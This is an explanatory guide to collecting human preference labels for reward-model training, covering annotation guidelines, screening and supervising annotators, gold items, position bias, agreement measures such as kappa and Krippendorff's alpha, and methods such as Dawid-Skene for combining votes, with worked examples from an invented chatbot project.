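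With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 crowd workers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that these times were uninformative because the workers also had to fill in strengths, categories and reasons. Using the workers' stated strength of preference ("slight" or "clear") raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

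Using agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair did work. It gained 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving helps someone who already has four judgments per pair, but it doesn't justify buying the extra judgments. In the invented project, only the 2,000 overlap pairs have several judgments, and three annotators can only split 3–0 or 2–1. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of preference strength, since everyone may prefer the list without a typo while hardly caring about the difference.

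The invented project could sensibly use a four-step scale (A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B much better), with separate options for "neither is acceptable" and "cannot judge". The project would first train on the winner alone, then test whether adding the strength ratings improves accuracy on the held-out set. It can also log response times with little effort, but the timer should stop before the annotator starts typing a reason.

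### What the guidelines have to settle

Here is an instruction that leaves nearly everything open:

> Choose the better response.

An annotator who loves hiking could reasonably pick the list with the boots. A repaired version, also invented, might read:

> Read the whole conversation and write one sentence on what the user wants. Choose the response that serves this user better, even if you would prefer the other yourself. Look up any claim that could change your choice. If only one response contains an error that could mislead the user on something important, choose the other, even if it is less well written. Ignore length unless the user asked for a certain length or the extra text gets in the way. If a response could help someone cause serious harm, follow the safety page first. If you cannot tell what the user wants or cannot check a decisive claim, choose "cannot judge".

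The opening sentence borrows from Project Lily, whose contractors summarise the request before rating the replies. Judging on someone else's behalf may also have a benefit, because a labeller who didn't write the prompt has less reason to reward a reply for flattering the person who did. Lambert mentions a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the responses.

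The rule about errors matters most when helpfulness, truth and safety conflict. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The team therefore trained the reward model on a different priority from the one it tested. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, which makes each question easier to answer but leaves the developer to balance the two in training.

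HelpSteer3's annotators rank responses by overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and use length and complexity only to break ties. They weigh errors by their impact as well as their number. In the guidelines' example, a response that names the right winner of the Euro 2024 football final but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names the wrong winner. Safety hardly enters the ranking, because annotators skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice. They would skip the eviction question from the earlier section. A company whose chatbot answers such questions needs a rule for judging the answers. Sencar and colleagues' scholars treated factual accuracy as a threshold when writing answers, and the repaired instruction does the same for comparing them.

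Guidelines can also affect a reward model in ways that only show up later. HelpSteer3's coding annotators had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, barely better than guessing. The HelpSteer3 team suspects this is because the benchmark counts only whether the code works. Both standards are reasonable, but a developer who cares most about working code has to say so in the instructions.

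The guidelines need an explicit rule on fact-checking because it takes time that annotators may not be paid for. HelpSteer3 encouraged web searches and banned AI tools. In the invented project, spending two minutes checking facts for a third of the judgments would take about 156 hours in total. Without fact-checking, the reward model may learn to prefer polished but incorrect answers, as may have happened in Bai and colleagues' project. The guidelines should also specify whether annotators judge facts in old conversations as of the day of the chat or the day of labelling.

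### Left and right

Some annotators favour whichever response they see first or last. In HelpSteer2, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Stronger models' responses could have been shown second more often, so this may not be bias. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, annotators preferred the first response by 43% to 37%, but the first responses also got higher ratings when shown alone, so they were probably better.

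Random order avoids the puzzle. The interface should flip a coin for every judgment and store the result. If the new chatbot's response always appeared on the right, a habit of picking the right-hand side would look like a preference for the new chatbot. Randomising doesn't correct the individual labels, but it turns a misleading pattern into noise. In the overlap set, each annotator needs a separate coin flip, or a shared habit will look like agreement. Across 14,000 judgments with a winner, the left-hand response should win between 49.2% and 50.8% of the time, and a figure well outside that range points to a habit. (Model labellers have order biases of their own, which a later section covers.)

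### Changing the guidelines

The first version of any guideline will have gaps. Lambert describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly batches, with the early weeks for calibration, and expects teams to throw out more of the early data. Those early weeks are the time to rewrite the rules. If a project tells annotators in week four to stop rewarding long answers, the reward model will receive opposite labels for similar pairs, with no indication that the rule changed. Nie and colleagues credit consistent guidelines for keeping Meta's old labels usable.

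Some guideline changes can't wait, such as adding a missing rule about medical advice, so each label should record which version of the guidelines it was made under. Before combining labels from different versions, the project could have annotators rejudge 200 old pairs under the new rules and another 200 under the old rules. If 30% of labels flip in the first group and 28% in the second, most of the flips are ordinary inconsistency and the project can keep the old labels. If the figures are 45% and 28%, the project should relabel the kinds of pair that the new rules affect.

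## Choosing, assigning and supervising annotators

Annotators who have guidelines may still not read a long conversation to the end or look up a claim. A project also has to find capable annotators, decide who judges which pairs, and notice when someone has stopped trying. Researchers seldom describe how they did this. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of studies in which people judge long machine-written texts, found that 6% of papers reported filtering steps such as attention checks, and 22% described procedures for ensuring annotation quality.

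Suppose the invented project hires 40 annotators, so that each makes 350 of the 14,000 judgments.

### Recruiting and testing

Ouyang and colleagues described their screening for InstructGPT unusually fully. They found candidates through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and looked at four things:

1. How often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example toxic, sexual or political.
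2. How often the candidate's rankings of responses matched the researchers'.
3. How well the candidate wrote replies to sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7.
4. Which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech about.

The rough cutoffs were 75% for each kind of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the writing. The team asked the fourth question because it wanted to cover many groups but could not legally hire based on demographics.

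A 75% cutoff for rankings is high, given that researchers in the earlier summarisation project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. A test like this partly selects people who share the researchers' tastes, and it may not make the labels more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and these annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

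The researchers also checked whether their reward models had merely learned the habits of particular annotators. They split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new group and 72.4% on the groups used for training. The small drop is reassuring, but the test covered only annotators from the same pool.

According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, AI companies now also look for people who can judge whether a text is clear, accurate and natural, and some advertise for journalists and editors. A work sample is better evidence of these skills than a CV, so the invented project could pay each candidate to judge 20 pairs from its own log, including some that need a fact check.

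### Practice before the real work

The fullest account of current practice is Meta's *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each annotator first completed ten practice tasks in the same format as the real ones.

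Some practice tasks tested attention. For example, a prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one of the four responses would be an essay. The others might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two tests had to leave. The team organised annotators into queues of 500 people who shared a country and language, and no queue could start real work until it had passed 85% of its tests.

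A queue could meet that bar even if one person in five clicked at random. Someone who clicks at random has a 25% chance of passing a test with four options, so if careful annotators always pass, the queue would score 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 25% = 85%. The tests made up 9.4% of practice tasks, or about one per person, so few people could have failed two at this stage.

A second check, which probably caught more, required annotators to explain their choices. Auditors graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations, and at least 85% of those graded had to be of medium or high quality before a queue could move on.

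Practice can also teach annotators. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a project on judging generated video, annotators completed 30 practice items, and the team went over their wrong or ambiguous answers with them. For the invented project, a good practice item comes with an agreed answer and a reason, such as that the list with the hiking boots loses because the user has only a small backpack.

### Who labels which pairs

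Some pairs need an expert. A nurse is more likely than a travel writer to notice a dangerous dose, and a travel writer may know more about packing. It is tempting to give the nurse every medical pair, but that creates a problem:

| Annotator (invented) | Medical pairs | Longer response chosen | Other pairs | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 300 | 70% | 0 | – |
| Ben | 0 | – | 300 | 50% |
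| Chloe | 0 | – | 300 | 50% |

Ana may have preferred longer answers to medical questions because those questions need them or because she likes long answers. The table can't show which explanation is right, and more labels from Ana wouldn't help. The reward model isn't told who made each label, so it would learn that medical answers should be long. If Ana had also labelled the medical part of the held-out set, the model would score well there even if it had only learned her taste.

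The remedy is to give all three people some medical pairs and some travel pairs. If they all choose the longer response for about 70% of medical pairs, the topic is the likely cause. If only Ana does, and she also does it for travel questions, the habit is hers. When the medical pairs need expertise, the project should hire at least three qualified people and give each of them ordinary pairs too.

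The same confusion can arise when comparing vendors. The gap between HelpSteer3's two vendors, for example, could have come from the annotators or the prompts. Having bilingual annotators judge pairs in both languages would help to separate these two causes.

If one annotator works only in the first week and another only in the last, a change in the labels could come from the different annotators, changes to the guidelines or a new version of the chatbot. Each weekly batch should therefore contain a mixture of topics and annotators. A limit of perhaps 500 judgments per person, or 3.6% of the total, keeps a fast annotator from doing much more than everyone else.

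The overlap pairs should also be spread across different groups of annotators. Each of the 40 annotators gets 150 overlap pairs and 200 others. If the same three people always shared their overlap pairs, the project could compare them only with each other, and three people with the same bad habit would look reliable because they agreed. Drawing three annotators at random for each pair gives everyone 300 comparisons spread across the other 39. Any two people would share only about eight pairs, too few to compare them directly, but 300 comparisons are enough to see whether one person disagrees with the rest unusually often. For expert topics, all three annotators must come from the qualified group.

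### Gold items and repeated pairs

An attention test shows only that an annotator looked at the responses, but a gold item can also test judgment. The eviction question from an earlier section would work well as a gold item because its answer can be worked out by counting days.

A few gold items are not enough, however, to show whether an annotator is guessing. Someone who guesses on ten two-way items has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. The table also covers an annotator who guesses half the time and a careful one. It assumes that annotators get 90% of gold items right when they read them properly.

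| Gold items | Pass mark | Pure guesser passes | Half-time guesser passes | Careful annotator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 38% | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 24% | 4% |
| 30 | 24 | 0.07% | 16% | 3% |

With ten items, the project would expect to fail about three of its 40 annotators even if all of them were careful. It makes more sense to respond to a low score by giving the annotator more gold items and reading some of their work. Thirty items each would add 1,200 judgments, or about 9% to the labelling budget. The project also has to replace gold items regularly, since annotators talk to each other.

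Gold items work badly for questions of taste. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that real differences in preference make it hard to tell whether an annotator is making an effort. It proposes using a reward model to choose the items. A reward model can suggest pairs with a clear winner, but people should decide the correct answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) allowed for some disagreement by collecting three expert ratings per item and accepting any rating between the lowest and the highest. For comparisons, the equivalent rule would be to use a pair as a gold item only if all the experts choose the same response.

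Showing an annotator the same pair twice tests their consistency without requiring a correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes expert checking as the industry's main form of quality control, argues that it can take too many samples for preference data, and proposes checking whether annotators agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In the invented project, a 6% rate gives 21 repeats each. Even then, a measured consistency of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so repeats can identify someone who answers almost at random but cannot rank the others. Repeats also miss lazy habits, because an annotator who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent.

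### Contractors who use AI or choose badly on purpose

A week after the article on Project Lily, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor called using AI the surest way to lose the work quickly. Another admitted to using it and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, said that its contracts ban the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

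Some contractors review the work of others. An internal document tells these reviewers not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, or other AI tools, including Grammarly and translation tools. To spot AI-generated work, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and are supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue.

That caution is sensible because honest workers can show the same signs. If 5% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a warning sign appears in the work of 80% of them and 10% of everyone else, it would flag 400 people who use AI and 950 who don't. Zhang and colleagues also removed people for suspected AI use in their written reasons. Even annotators who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese had to write those reasons in English, so some may have used AI only to translate an honest opinion.

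Hidden AI use can affect annotators' choices as well as their written reasons. If an annotator lets a chatbot choose the winner, the project gets a model's preference instead of the human judgment it paid for. Two annotators who use the same chatbot would also tend to agree, so they could be mistaken for the best on the team. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgments on how AI agents handle private information, showed annotators an AI-written comparison of the two responses only after they had submitted their own choice and explanation. They could then revise their answer. This helps annotators catch details they missed and keeps a record of their judgment before they saw the comparison.

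Cox also spoke to a worker who had trained models for several AI companies and tried to sabotage them by choosing at random or picking the worst response. The worker doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right when each type of prompt is spread across many annotators. If 90% of annotators would choose A, and one of 40 annotators always picks the worse response, the share for A falls only to about 88%. But if that annotator labels every medical pair, the reward model learns to give worse medical answers higher scores.

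A saboteur who doesn't notice the gold items is easy to catch, because they will get nearly all of them wrong, and someone guessing would score 0 or 1 out of 10 only about 1% of the time. But a saboteur who reads carefully enough to find the worst response may also recognise a gold item and answer it correctly. They will find it harder to hide their disagreement with colleagues across the overlap set.

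### Pay, time limits and unclear metrics

The most detailed evidence on working conditions comes from campaigners. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, is the work of a union for staff and contractors at Google's parent company and an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and not all of the respondents judged chatbot responses. Some results:

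| Survey question | Result |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage | $15 |
| Not paid for qualification tests | 53% |
| Not paid for training | 26% |
| Metrics for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear | 86% |
| Regularly given tasks without adequate training | 87% by the report's summary |
| Suspended at some point | 31%, of whom 88% were unpaid meanwhile |

About 69% worked to an average estimated time per task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described spending ten minutes on a video and being paid for five, so working carefully halved the worker's hourly pay. Another had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. Limits like these give annotators good reason to skim, skip the fact check or ask a chatbot. OpenAI's reviewers also look for fast work as one sign of AI use, so a tight time limit makes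 it harder to tell honest workers from dishonest ones.

Not all annotators are poorly paid. Community Alignment's vendor paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The Reuters Institute interviewed four journalists, of whom two earned more from AI work than from journalism and two earned less. But the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which conducted more than 50 interviews for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reports that the labelling company Outlier mostly did not pay for training and meetings.

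None of these sources compares the labels that people produce under different conditions, so they cannot show how much a higher wage or a longer time limit would improve accuracy. The invented project could test the effect of its time limit by removing it from a random half of its batches and comparing scores on gold items. Whatever the result, the project should pay annotators for tests and training, and base its time estimates on how long staff take to do the task, including the fact checks.

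### Feedback and removal

Annotators who do poor work should usually be told what they did wrong before they are dismissed. Zhang and colleagues mainly gave annotators extra guidance when problems arose, though they also removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. *MultiWorldBench* inspected 20% of each batch and, if more than 10% of the inspected answers were wrong, had a different annotator redo the whole batch.

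Useful feedback includes a particular pair, the correct answer and the guideline that supports it. It should cover only clear violations of the guidelines, or annotators will learn to guess what the reviewer likes. Suspected AI use is harder to discuss. OpenAI's reviewers may not tell people why they suspect it, because that would make it easier to hide. But workers in the union survey complained of being suspended without being told why, and one former Outlier worker waited three months for a manager to reverse an apparently automatic suspension. A project can keep its warning signs private and still let a second person review the case and hear the annotator's side.

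After removing an annotator, the team has to decide what to do with their labels. *PrivacyAlign* deleted everything from annotators after a manual review confirmed that their work was poor, while *Play Favorites* had other people redo the work of those who repeatedly failed attention checks. Relabelling is better when the removed person covered a rare topic. If every annotator works on a mix of all topics, deleting the work of one annotator in 40 removes 2.5% of the judgments, spread across every topic. Disagreeing with colleagues is not alone a good enough reason to remove someone, since they may want something different from a response.

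### Whose preferences the project collects

A group of forty careful annotators can still be demographically narrow. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) studied how much the choice of annotators matters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. The UK and US samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked with 21 chatbots, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses by their own standards.

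Chatbot rankings depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places among those in the US. Some of this may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The researchers then had various samples choose a favourite model and measured how well it suited everyone else. Models chosen only by men tended to be worse for people who were not men. Samples of 100 white Americans appeared to choose slightly better for the US population as a whole than representative samples of the same size, but worse for non-white people, so a good average can hide a worse result for a minority. No model was the first choice of a majority, and the most popular one in the US sample had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown with three others.

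Zhang and colleagues add that diverse annotators are of little use if the responses are all alike. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, participants chose among responses written to express different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. Preferences varied widely within each country and in similar ways across countries, so country quotas alone would not capture the variety. The English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preference scores. This figure overstates the gap because it excludes every case in which people chose an ordinary chatbot response, which Americans did 61% of the time.

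Zhang and colleagues also found that four ordinary candidate responses sampled from a model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They then trained chatbots towards particular values, using a language model as both labeller and judge. Training on ordinary samples barely changed most of the chatbots, even when the samples came from 21 models. Chatbots fine-tuned on the varied responses usually won 55% to 90% of comparisons with the original. Questions about grief, family or religion may need varied candidates, though requests for something like a packing list rarely do.

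Recruiting a representative group was difficult even for Meta. The Indian sample was 69% male, and annotators over 55 often needed help by video call. The team ran a second wave to fill gaps and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

Community Alignment asked annotators for their own opinions, whereas the invented project asks them to judge on the user's behalf. Annotators will probably do that better for users like themselves, so the project should recruit from the countries and language groups that use its chatbot. It should also store a pseudonymous annotator ID with every label. If annotators agree to share their age group and background, the project can also check whether the reward model predicts choices much less accurately for some groups than for others.

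## Measuring agreement and interpreting disagreement

In the invented project, three annotators judge each of the 2,000 pairs in the overlap set. Each pair gives three comparisons between annotators, for a total of 6,000. Raw agreement is the share of these comparisons in which both annotators chose the same response. If they did so in 4,080 comparisons, raw agreement is 68%.

To interpret that figure, the project needs to know how often annotators would agree by chance. If the interface shuffles the two responses and offers no tie option, two annotators who guess will agree half the time. Chance agreement can be much higher on other questions. Suppose a project asks whether a response is unsafe, and two annotators each answer "no" 95% of the time without reading the response. They would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of responses.

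### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the product of the two annotators' rates for each possible answer, summed over all answers, as in the safety example. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. The overlap set's 68% agreement gives a kappa of (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36. If the two safety annotators matched on 92% of responses, their kappa would be only 0.16.

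Plain kappa suits two annotators and answers with no natural order. On a graded scale it would treat a near miss as harshly as a complete reversal, so projects use a weighted version:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared distance between the two answers) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

On a scale from −2 ("A much better") to 2 ("B much better"), a pair of neighbouring answers adds 1 to the total and a pair at opposite extremes adds 16.

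Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if each judges only some of the pairs:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two judgments of the same pair, and D_e is the average disagreement between two judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset. For a simple choice, each disagreement counts as 1 and each match as 0. For a graded scale, the squared distance between the two ratings is a common measure. In the overlap set, D_o is 0.32 and D_e is 0.5, so alpha is also 0.36.

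Alpha suits the overlap set because any two annotators share only about eight pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev also used it when they pooled four labels per pair. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, chose weighted Cohen's kappa instead because their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely judged the same items. That is an odd reason to avoid alpha, since it works well when annotators share few items.

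### From agreement to accuracy

Assume that every pair has a right answer, that each annotator finds it 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. With three annotators, the 2,000 pairs divide like this:

| Vote | Share of pairs | Number of pairs | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
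| 3–0 | 52% | 1,040 | 98.5% |
| 2–1 | 48% | 960 | 80% |
| All pairs | 100% | 2,000 | 89.6% |

A 2–1 majority is no more reliable than one annotator, because two of the votes cancel out. Overall, voting raises the number of correct labels from 1,600 to 1,792 but requires 4,000 extra judgments. The same 4,000 judgments would have produced 3,200 correct labels on new pairs. Voting is therefore an inefficient way to produce training data, and the main reason to collect an overlap set is measurement.

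The invented overlap set, at 2,000 pairs, is larger than necessary even for that. The project could measure overall agreement to within about 3 percentage points with 500 pairs. Using 2,000 reduces the margin to about 1.5 points and provides enough pairs to check each language group separately. Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool, while the invented annotators make 43% of their judgments on the overlap set.

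The calculation also runs backwards, from agreement to accuracy:

accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With this formula, 68% agreement between annotators gives an estimated accuracy of 80%, and 73% agreement gives 84%. On real data the estimate is usually too high, because some pairs are harder than others. For example, if annotators are always right on half the pairs and right 60% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 80%. But they agree 76% of the time, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 86%.

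The error is larger if annotators make the same mistakes. Imagine that they are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, while the remaining fifth contain a polished wrong answer that fools 80% of them:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of one annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 86% |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 80% | 92% |
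| Accuracy of a majority of three | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| Share of unanimous labels that are right | 98.5% | 87% |

The project with shared mistakes looks much better when judged by agreement. Voting barely improves its labels, because the annotators who skipped the fact check outvote the one who did it. Gold items or an expert review can expose this problem, but more votes from the same people can't.

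### Published agreement rates

Most published agreement figures come from the people who built the dataset, often after they had removed some of the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the individual annotations behind two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

| Source | Task and scale | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries, leaving out "no preference" | Annotators with each other | 72% |
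| Stiennon and colleagues | Same | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking of four to nine responses | Annotators with each other | 72.6% (screened), 77.3% (unscreened) |
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two chat responses | Annotators with researchers | About 63% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | A, B or no preference | Annotators with each other | 59%, weighted κ 0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer2, helpfulness from 1 to 5 | Annotators, after filtering | Weighted κ 0.791 |
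| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Six-step preference | Annotators, after filtering | Weighted κ 0.890 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2, difference between two helpfulness ratings | Annotators, including high-disagreement pairs | Weighted κ 0.389 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref, preference with ties and two strengths | Annotators with each other | Weighted κ 0.268 |

Ranking these projects by their agreement would be a mistake, partly because the percentages are not comparable. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators had three options, so they would agree by chance only 36% of the time. Their 59% agreement corresponds to an unweighted kappa of about 0.36, the same as 68% agreement on a question with two options.

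Agreement depends just as much on how difficult the pairs are. Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% when one summary came from a model and the other from a person. A ranking of nine responses includes the comparison between the best and the worst, which is usually easy. Ouyang and colleagues also told annotators to skip very unclear requests, which removes some of the cases where they were most likely to disagree.

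Bai and colleagues measured 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers, two groups with different training and goals. The team mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and selected them for their writing rather than their agreement with anyone. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor, yet they trained useful reward models on the data. A reward model can average out a lot of inconsistency over tens of thousands of pairs.

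Agreement can also fall because a chatbot has improved and both its responses are now good. To check whether their annotators had changed, Stiennon and colleagues had them compare an early model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches. The share of annotators preferring each kind stayed roughly constant.

Filtering has the largest effect on these figures. Agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 began at 0.465, rose to 0.706 during collection and reached 0.791 in the final data. Part of the rise came from clearer guidelines and more reviews. But Wang and colleagues also filtered the ratings much as they did the preferences, keeping the three most similar and dropping items whose ratings varied widely. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. In total, they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

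Keeping the most similar answers would produce agreement even from people who never read the responses. If five annotators toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three coins always match. Keep those three and the agreement is 100%. The effect is weaker on a graded scale but works in the same direction. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's preference data, dropping the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72. A project should therefore publish its agreement before filtering, whatever it does with the labels afterwards. (The 0.389 for HelpSteer2 is low partly for another reason, since a difference between two ratings contains the noise of both.)

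### Asking the same person again

If two annotators disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Asking each of them again helps to tell these apart. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* from October 2026, described earlier, did this without showing its ten participants their first answers:

| First answer | Chose the same response again | Rate |
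|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else wanted. They still failed to repeat about a third of their choices. The overall rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 changes were presumably moves to a tie rather than reversals. The researchers then tested their reward models only on the "much better" judgments.

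If an annotator picks the response she prefers 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, she will make the same choice both times she sees a pair 68% of the time. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time. An agreement rate of around 70% is therefore no evidence that annotators have different preferences.

With both measurements, a project can estimate how much real disagreement it has. Let s be the rate at which people agree with themselves and a the rate at which they agree with each other. If everyone is equally inconsistent, the share of comparisons in which two annotators have opposite preferences is:

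d = (s − a) / (2s − 1)

If hypothetical annotators repeat their own choices 80% of the time and match each other 68% of the time, then d, the estimated share of comparisons on which two annotators have different preferences, is 0.12 / 0.6, or 20%. With 21 repeated pairs from each of 40 annotators, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The estimate will be too high if annotators remember their earlier answers. It also counts a consistent bad habit as a real preference.

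### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues investigated why annotators disagree by reading pairs that had received conflicting labels. MultiPref, one of their two datasets, has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each, two from people with relevant expertise and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. With two labels from each group, researchers can see when the four annotators split evenly and check whether the experts agree with each other.

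Setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, there were significant preferences in both directions. These are the causes that the researchers identified, and a pair can have more than one:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
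|---|---|---|
| Unclear request, which the responses interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
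| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Refusals are much more common in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator errors. The table makes that plausible but is not strong evidence for it. Three of the researchers assigned the causes after the fact, and they agreed only moderately on the categories, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. When a pair contains a long response and a short one, the annotators may still have disagreed for a reason other than length, such as one of them having skimmed.

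Frequent disagreement is weak evidence that annotators' preferences really differ. If four annotators are each right 88% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will not all agree on 40% of pairs. Pairs on which annotators report strong preferences in opposite directions are better evidence, since a careless annotator has less reason to report a strong preference.

Two other results suggest that noise is a large part of the problem, at least in some projects. Agreement between Stiennon's researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion can expose overlooked errors, but it can also lead people to defer to the most persuasive colleague. Dsouza and Kovatchev checked whether annotators disagreed about the same pairs when they rated responses separately as when they compared them. The correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, whereas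 an inherently divisive pair should divide people in both. But each pair had only two annotators, too few to measure how divisive it was, so the correlation would have been low anyway.

Whether a disagreement is real also depends on what annotators are asked. If the project asks for an annotator's own opinion, she can legitimately prefer a longer packing list. In the invented project, however, she judges on the user's behalf, and the Lisbon user has asked for a shorter list, so choosing the longer one is a mistake. When a request is unclear, two careful annotators may guess differently at what the user meant, even though they would agree if they could ask her.

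The project should therefore have someone read about 100 of the pairs its annotators disagreed on before changing anything. If many contain a factual error that one annotator missed, annotators need more time for fact-checking. If annotators are interpreting a rule in different ways, the guidelines need rewriting. If they are guessing what the user wanted, they should choose "cannot judge" more often. The remaining disagreements are differences in taste, which better supervision will not remove.

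### Combining several labels

The project also has to turn its three labels per overlap pair into something a reward model can learn from. There are four main ways to do it:

| Method | What a 2–1 vote for A becomes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | One right answer; equally reliable annotators |
| Dawid-Skene | A probability that depends on who cast each vote | One right answer; independent mistakes; a stable error rate for each annotator |
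| Soft label | 67% for A | Votes reflect how users would divide |
| Mean and spread | Evidence about a response's average value and how much opinions vary | Opinions of a response follow a bell curve |

**Majority vote** is the simplest method, and it gives a 2–1 split the same label as a unanimous vote. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority of three annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one annotator. If annotators and researchers were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the expected figure would be 78%, so voting worked about as well as it could. But the result would be the same if 17% of people genuinely preferred the less popular response on every pair, in which case voting would have removed minority opinions rather than errors.

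**Dawid-Skene.** The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published this method in 1979. It gives more weight to reliable annotators, without needing to know the right answers in advance:

1. Take the majority vote on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often they choose A when A is better and how often they choose B when B is better.
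3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that A is better for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest case, where an annotator is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, their vote has this weight:

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

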